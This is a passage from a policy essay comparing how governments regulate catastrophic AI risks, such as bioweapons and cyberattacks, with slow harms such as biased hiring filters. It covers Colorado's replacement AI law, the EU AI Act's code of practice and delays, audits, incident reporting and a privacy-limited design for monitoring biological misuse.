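The imaginary hiring filter turned away 38,000 of 50,000 qualified women, including 3,000 who would have passed at the men's rate. Under the new law, all 38,000 would receive a letter explaining that software had influenced the decision. That is a real improvement on the standard rejection email, because a woman who suspects bias would know what to ask about. But she would not learn from the letter that men passed more often, and the law would not require the employer to find out. The old law's yearly assessment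 was the part most likely to uncover the gap.

Human review could help some of them. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a trained reviewer who can overrule the software and who examines the underlying evidence instead of simply accepting the result. This is a sensible safeguard, because people readily accepted biased hiring advice in the experiment with a simulated AI model. It will be hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a reviewer agreed with the software or just deferred to it.

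Under the replacement law, a company also can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that Colorado's law is broader in one respect than California's new privacy rules on automated decisions. It applies wherever software materially influences the outcome, while California's rules apply where software substantially replaces human judgement.

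Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. For the first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need an extra employee for two days a week. The court agreement also suspends enforcement of any replacement passed in the same session until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law could therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 while enforcement is still suspended.

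*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticises the loss of the duty of care and the assessments, and adds that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, accepted that the first had been "pretty aggressive". According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senate president James Rashad Coleman said at the signing that he had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job as James and got it. The new law does not require employers to test their software for that kind of difference.

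Other states have not followed a single pattern. In June 2026 Connecticut passed one act that addresses both kinds of harm, covering hiring software, companion chatbots and frontier models. Its parts take effect on different dates. Since 1 October, employers there have been unable to cite their use of an automated system as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### How Europe arrived at four systemic risks

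The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. Developers of the most capable models must assess "systemic risks", which the act defines as risks that are specific to those models' most advanced capabilities and have a large impact on the European market. The definition mentions public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how developers can comply.

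The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. In the third, in March 2025, the drafters moved it to a second list of risks that developers could consider if they chose. The final code of July 2025 specifies four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
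- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested to the Commission in March 2025. They argued that a code should not narrow a law passed by elected legislators, and that it was dangerous to make addressing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected the public's access to reliable information.

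The drafters had a reasonable legal argument for the change. A systemic risk must be specific to highly capable models, but even an old, simple program can discriminate against job applicants. Discrimination by such a program belongs under the high-risk rules, which apply to the employer's use of software rather than the model behind it. The critics could reply that when thousands of companies build on one model, its biases spread in a way that a small program's could not, which is close to what "systemic" means.

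The final code partly addresses the protest. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond those listed, and must deal with any that qualify. The list also includes manipulation, which is partly a slow harm because it can weaken public trust. Developers must study biological weapons regardless of their own view of the risk, but because discrimination is no longer on the list, they can conclude that their models' biases are not systemic.

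### European delays and European bans

The argument that other rules would deal with discrimination weakened a year later. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The new dates are now law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on sale before its deadline is exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

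If the imaginary hiring filter turned away 3,000 women a year, it would turn away another 4,000 during a 16-month delay. The high-risk rules might not have caught all of these cases, and European equality and data protection law still applies during the delay. But an employer that buys a filter in November 2027 could use it for years without meeting the new standards.

The delay does not clearly put preventing attacks ahead of preventing slower harms. The postponed rules cover critical infrastructure and border control as well as employment and education, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Legislators whose main aim was to protect power grids from AI would presumably not have postponed the infrastructure rules.

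The same legislation bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026 and extend to general tools whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions against such material. The first ban followed a scandal over Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. By the same date, makers of older systems had to start marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, which may ease public doubt about what is real.

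Developers of all kinds of AI systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They don't have to do so, but the permission removes an obstacle, because an employer that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't easily check whether its software rejects one group more often. A government hostile to the idea of algorithmic discrimination would have had little reason to grant this permission.

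### Which explanation fits

If policymakers thought catastrophe mattered most, they should have been willing to spend money or impose duties to prevent it. Britain's spending and the new duties in Illinois fit that explanation fairly well. The American federal record fits it less well, since the government's main agreement with AI companies is voluntary. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill that dealt with catastrophe, is also evidence against it.

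Hostility to anti-discrimination rules explains the federal intervention in Colorado much better. The Justice Department (2026) argues that the law would make companies prevent unintended unequal effects and would excuse discrimination meant to promote diversity. One of its officials complained of "woke DEI ideology". Another said such laws threatened national security, but the threat he described was falling behind in the AI race, not weapons. Colorado could have met the objection about diversity by deleting one exemption. The wider objection to rules about unequal effects goes back at least to Trump's April 2025 order on unintentional discrimination, which was not limited to AI. An administration with these views would probably have opposed Colorado's law even if nobody had worried about AI and bioweapons.

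Cost is a better explanation than that hostility for why Colorado's own Democrats voted for the replacement and why the EU delayed its rules. Colorado's old law would have applied to employers, landlords, lenders, hospitals and schools across the state, while the main duties in the laws on catastrophe fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A legislator who thought pandemics no more important than discrimination could therefore still vote for SB 53 and against a law like Colorado's, because far fewer voters and local businesses would have to pay.

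In Europe the delay was part of a general campaign to reduce regulation. The Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Officials had also not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, neither of the two members who led the work mentioned catastrophic risk. Arba Kokalari said the aim was to cut red tape and build technology companies in Europe, and Michael McNamara stressed legal certainty and the ban on fake nudes.

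Industry pressure is hard to separate from cost, because companies usually complain about cost, but the pressure probably helps explain the form of the laws. SB 1047 would have required audits and a way to shut models down, and its successor mostly requires disclosure. Colorado's first law required companies to prevent discrimination, and its successor also mostly requires disclosure. Both laws became weaker in the same way despite covering very different subjects, which suggests that companies accept publishing documents more readily than meeting a standard. Illinois's audits are an exception to this pattern.

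A dispute over a Minnesota law helps test these explanations. The state banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban violated free speech. The Justice Department again sided with xAI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The law doesn't cover race or sex discrimination in hiring or lending, so hostility to such rules can't be the department's only motive. A general dislike of state AI laws, or concern for free speech, could explain the department's position in both cases. A judge refused xAI an injunction in September, mainly because it had waited about three months to sue, and xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026).

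### Slow harms that still get attention

Strong political interest in child safety and intimate images suggests that governments have not abandoned slow harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. His December 2025 order against state AI laws called for a federal law that would override many of them but leave child safety laws in place.

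States are also using laws they already have. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. No court has decided these cases, so they are evidence of officials' priorities, not of how much harm the chatbot did.

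These harms differ from discrimination in ways that matter to politicians. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude image of her knows she has been wronged, and so do her parents, whereas a woman rejected by a biased filter usually doesn't know. Child protection also has supporters in both American parties, while rules about unequal effects on different groups divide them. Legislators seem to stay attentive to harms with angry, identifiable victims, even when those harms build up gradually, and they may most neglect harms that only statistics can reveal.

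The EU's high-risk rules for recruitment and for critical infrastructure are due to start on the same day in December 2027. If legislators postponed only the recruitment rules a second time, after officials had finished the standards for both, that would be much stronger evidence than there is now that they care more about protecting infrastructure than about preventing discrimination, although compliance costs could also explain the delay.

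## Whether the same measures can reduce both kinds of harm

If one set of laws and inspectors could reduce both kinds of harm, a government would have less need to choose between them. Six measures might do this: pre-release testing, independent audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, legal liability and more expert public staff. All six can help against both attacks and discrimination, but most need to be designed differently for each.

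### What testers can find in a model

Testing a model before release works well for detecting dangerous knowledge. A virologist can ask the model for help with a pathogen, and a correct, detailed answer is a warning sign no matter who might later ask the same question. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

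Discrimination depends much more on where and how somebody uses the model. Suppose a model scores equally qualified women a tenth of a standard deviation below men on average, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve. If a supermarket sets a cut-off that half of the men pass, about 46% of the women pass, which is 92% of the men's rate. If a bank uses the same model with a cut-off that only 1% of the men pass, about 0.76% of the women pass, which is 76% of the men's rate. Only the bank falls below the American 80% rule of thumb.

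The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) made this wording the main variable in an audit of six models, and they recommend scoring the vocabulary of advertisements before using a model to hire.

When many employers use similar models, they may all reject the same applicants, and even a good test of each model on its own can't measure that overlap. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model more useful and better behaved. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Among the post-trained models,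 that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of bias against older people. Some of this agreement is harmless, since post-training also made the models better at picking well-matched applicants.

This contrast is one of degree. Testers can find some biases in a model alone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that five of seven models favoured women in hiring decisions without mentioning sex in their written reasoning. A model's danger also depends partly on its use, because a developer can loosen a filter after the test or a user can remove it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says that nobody can easily test the whole path from getting information to carrying out an attack. Still, one good laboratory can warn every government about a model's knowledge of pathogens, while testers must repeat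 a bias test for each important use.

### Who should face an audit

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine frontier model developers and to have access to their confidential records, computing hardware and staff. Their proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It does not list discrimination as a category and leaves out companies that only use other firms' models. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's defences against bioweapons without learning anything about the bank's cut-off.

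New York City's law on hiring software takes nearly the opposite approach. Employers must get an independent bias audit of a tool within the year before they use it, and publish the results. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. The supermarket and bank examples show why the audit's scope matters.

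The two kinds of audit could still support each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. A bias auditor could reuse the developer's documentation, then add data on the employer's applicants and cut-offs.

### Adding up the reports

A useful report about a possible attack is urgent and may concern one event, such as the theft of a model, while a useful report about discrimination may combine thousands of decisions that each look ordinary. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases and compared the criteria with existing laws. They found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly cover incidents only after harm has occurred, which is too late for a stolen model, and treat each incident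 separately, which hides gradual harm. Their own criteria flagged a wave of non-consensual deepfakes only by grouping the cases, and did not flag an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

Grouping reports from employers that use the same hiring filter can make discrimination much easier to detect. Suppose one employer's filter passes 30% of 250 men and 24% of 250 equally qualified women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so an inspector couldn't conclude much. If 20 employers reported the same figures, the probability of such a gap arising by chance in the combined data would be less than one in a billion.

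Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring harms that have no clear start or end the way banks monitor fraud, by tracking losses and raising an alert when they exceed a set tolerance. They think the most useful trigger is an abnormal change in the frequency or severity of harm. That trigger would miss a filter whose bias has stayed the same since its first day, so a system for monitoring discrimination also needs a fixed limit on the gap in outcomes between groups.

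A common incident report form is feasible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes one with boxes for discrimination and privacy violations and a question about how people were actually using the system. In the EU, however, reports about high-risk systems and reports about the most capable models go to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that these authorities have no duty to combine them. The 2026 amendments narrow this gap a little. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports about systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would usually exclude an employer's hiring filter built on another company's model.

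### Insiders, courts and inspectors

Whistleblower protection needs few changes to cover both kinds of harm, because employees who fear dismissal need the same job security whatever the danger, but their reports may need to go to different people. A developer's scientist who knows that a model gives working instructions for a pathogen should be able to tell officials with security clearance, not only a journalist. A bank analyst who finds that the bank's filter rejects older applicants has no such secret to protect, and the applicants may need the evidence in court. A law that protects only frontier developers' staff would also miss most of the people likely to notice discrimination, because there are far more employers than frontier developers.

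Liability works better for discrimination, since job applicants can sue under existing law and the employer is usually easy to find and able to pay. But *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying AI agents' claims, points out that applicants need a record of what the software concluded about them, which employers rarely provide.

The threat of paying damages is much weaker for a pandemic. A company worth $300 billion could pay at most 30% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, even if a court managed to trace the attack to its model. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the developers' safeguards in advance. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI harms altogether.

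None of these measures does much without public staff to enforce them. State auditors called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI.

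Biosecurity has a similar shortage. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose tamper-evident records of how people design biological sequences. They think the technology is ready but institutions have too little capacity to review the records and act on them.

| Measure | Against an attack | Against discrimination | What has to differ |
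|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Can find dangerous knowledge before release | Finds general tendencies but misses many effects of use | Bias tests must cover each employer's jobs and cut-offs |
| Independent audits | Check a developer's safeguards and security | Check real decisions about applicants | Who faces the audit, and how much the auditor publishes |
| Incident reporting | Can warn of thefts and near misses | Can reveal a pattern across many decisions | Immediate alerts for attacks, pooled rates for bias |
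| Whistleblower protection | Reveals risks that a developer hides | Reveals gaps that an employer hides | A secure channel for dangerous details |
| Liability | Weak after a catastrophe | Strong if applicants can get evidence | Insurance beforehand or compensation afterwards |
| Public-sector capacity | Needs scientists with security clearance | Needs investigators, lawyers and statisticians | Mostly the staff |

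### Measures that help one side only

Some of the best defences against a pandemic do nothing about bias. The plan that RAND (2026) published in August aims to prevent attacks at least ten times as severe as Covid-19, which had about 7 million confirmed deaths. It combines nine measures because a determined attacker could get round any one of them:

- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models
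- one expands checks on products that people could use to make a weapon, and on the customers who buy them
- three deter attackers through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and rapid outbreak response
- two detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs

Different layers of defence work against different attackers. Model safeguards might stop a lone attacker, but Guerra says they won't slow down a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Early detection and the risk of being identified might deter such a state.

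None of the nine addresses discrimination, and the closest overlap with slow harms is in privacy. Guerra models the control of dangerous biological data on the way scientists already share human genome data, which is to give approved researchers access without publishing everything. The same controls protect patients' privacy and keep the data from people who might misuse it.

DNA synthesis screening, part of the fourth measure, is the clearest example of a defence that helps prevent catastrophic misuse but doesn't reduce slow harms. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that suppliers compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Screening works even if the buyer got the design from a textbook, so it doesn't depend on controlling AI models.

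Screening has two main weaknesses. A database can miss a harmful sequence that doesn't resemble anything on the list, and design tools could make this problem worse. Suppliers in one country also can't stop orders placed elsewhere. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen. Laboratory controls, such as locked stores and vetted staff, add a barrier after delivery. Neither screening nor laboratory controls have any effect on discrimination by a hiring filter.

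The right to contest an automated decision also addresses only one kind of harm, in this case the slow kind. It could restore a wrongly refused benefit or get an applicant a second look, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist or help the victims of an epidemic. A government that adopted only measures that reduce both kinds of harm would give up both this right and DNA screening, which would be a large loss for the sake of a simpler programme.

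### Where security and rights conflict

RAND wants companies, agencies and governments to share warning signs, because someone who tries several models and suppliers may look harmless to each company. The argument for pooling information is the same as for the 20 employers, but pooling affects privacy very differently here, because investigators eventually have to identify the attacker, whereas inspectors can look for discrimination using only totals.

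Monitoring would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a billion people use AI models and 100 of them are planning a biological attack. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Many of those innocent people would probably be biologists, students or frightened patients, and reviewers would read their private questions.

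Identity checks would make it harder for an attacker to get a capable model, but they would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous and scientists without a well-known employer. Officials who approve users could discriminate by nationality, so the vetting would need its own bias audit. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra suggests tiers of access, with the strictest controls on the data most open to misuse. Tiered access is much easier to defend than checking the identity of everyone who asks a chatbot about biology.

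Secrecy is easier to limit, because an auditor can publish that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and whether the developer fixed it, while sharing the method used to defeat the safeguard only with officials who need it. Brundage and colleagues propose redacted public reports, with full versions for boards and in some cases regulators. A developer should put its bias results in a separate report, so that it can't withhold them along with the dangerous details.

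Security exemptions are harder to justify when they remove all outside review. A case about military AI targeting was dismissed under the reporting criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested, because the criteria kept existing legal exclusions for such uses. An agency may need to keep secret how it chooses targets or selects travellers for checks. Legislators could exempt those details from publication and still let judges or security-cleared civil-rights inspectors review whether the agency treats one ethnic group worse.

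Limits on open-weight models may create the most difficult conflict between reducing misuse and reducing slower harms. Developers cannot enforce safeguards after people download a model, and Guerra's team found that several open-weight models had abilities comparable to frontier models and safeguards that were easy to remove. But banning these models would leave fewer companies in control of the most capable AI, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the concentration of power among the most severe AI risks. A ban would also hinder research on bias. Bone and colleagues, for example, could compare models before and after post-training because developers had released both versions.

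A government could restrict specialised biological data and require tests before release, while leaving most open models alone. That would reduce the danger less than a ban would, especially if Guerra is right to doubt that anyone will ever make safeguards that users can't remove. It is still the better starting point unless tests show that a particular model gives dangerous help.

### A compromise on monitoring

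A company could look for biological misuse without keeping everyone's conversations for years. One possible design has five steps:

1. An automated filter checks requests about dangerous biology. The company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days and does not use the monitoring data for advertising or hiring.
2. It stores each flagged exchange under a code instead of the user's name, with access limited to a few trained reviewers.
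3. If two reviewers independently find good reason for concern, a separate employee may look up the account. Otherwise the company deletes the text within 30 days.
4. The company gives a name to the authorities only with a court order, or in an emergency that a judge reviews afterwards.
5. An outside auditor checks the deletions and publishes the number of false alarms, including whether the filter flags people writing in some languages more often.

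Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example clear 99% of the innocent people and still flag 95% of the attackers the filter caught. The company would then look up about 1,000 innocent people instead of 100,000, along with 94 of the 99 attackers. Reviewers would still have read 100,000 innocent people's messages, though without seeing their names.

However, short retention helps an attacker who spreads questions over many months. The company could keep a record of each flag for a year, with the code, date and type of concern but not the conversation. That would preserve some of the pattern RAND wants investigators to see, though a code that the company can trace to a person is still personal data.

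European legislators have accepted similar safeguards for a different conflict, between protecting privacy and detecting bias. Developers who need sensitive data to check for bias must first consider using other data, then hide identities, restrict access and sharing, and delete the data promptly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) adds a useful rule that an auditor may use traits such as race but must never enter them into the software that scores applicants.

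### One checklist for both

The most direct attempt to cover both kinds of harm in one framework is a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025). They build on the NIST risk framework and tell developers to identify what could make a model's effects severe or catastrophic. Their list includes correlated bias across large numbers of people and damage to public trust, as well as help with cyberweapons and biological weapons.

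This improves on treating bias as a minor fault, because the profile gives developers a reason to look for shared biases before release. The profile also recommends several of the measures in the table, including independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and adds ways for people to complain and get redress. Developers may leave dangerous details out of public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable bodies can see them.

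The profile is less useful for deciding which harm to reduce first. It has no scoring system for combining its factors, although a later version may add one. It suggests that developers consider estimating risks in deaths or years of healthy life lost, which would work well for a pandemic but miss most of what a rejected job applicant loses. It also quotes NIST's advice to stop development or deployment when severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the developer can manage them. Whether biased hiring is severe enough to stop a release depends largely on the risk tolerance each developer sets.

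Its other limit is that it mainly addresses developers. Barrett and colleagues say it doesn't provide all the guidance particular industries or applications may need. Saeri and colleagues give an example of why those needs differ. A hospital using an image model to diagnose skin cancer might harm patients with darker skin because the model is less accurate for them. A shop using the same model to process returned goods might lose money to fraudsters who have learned to fool it. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard list of risks, plus others chosen for their industry and their role in developing or using AI.

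The two approaches fit together reasonably well. The Berkeley profile asks developers to tell the businesses that build on their models about known biases and limitations, and to give those businesses a way to report problems. A hospital could then test the model on its own patients and send the results to the developer, which could warn other hospitals. But someone would have to require the hospital to run that test, which a voluntary guide for developers can't do.
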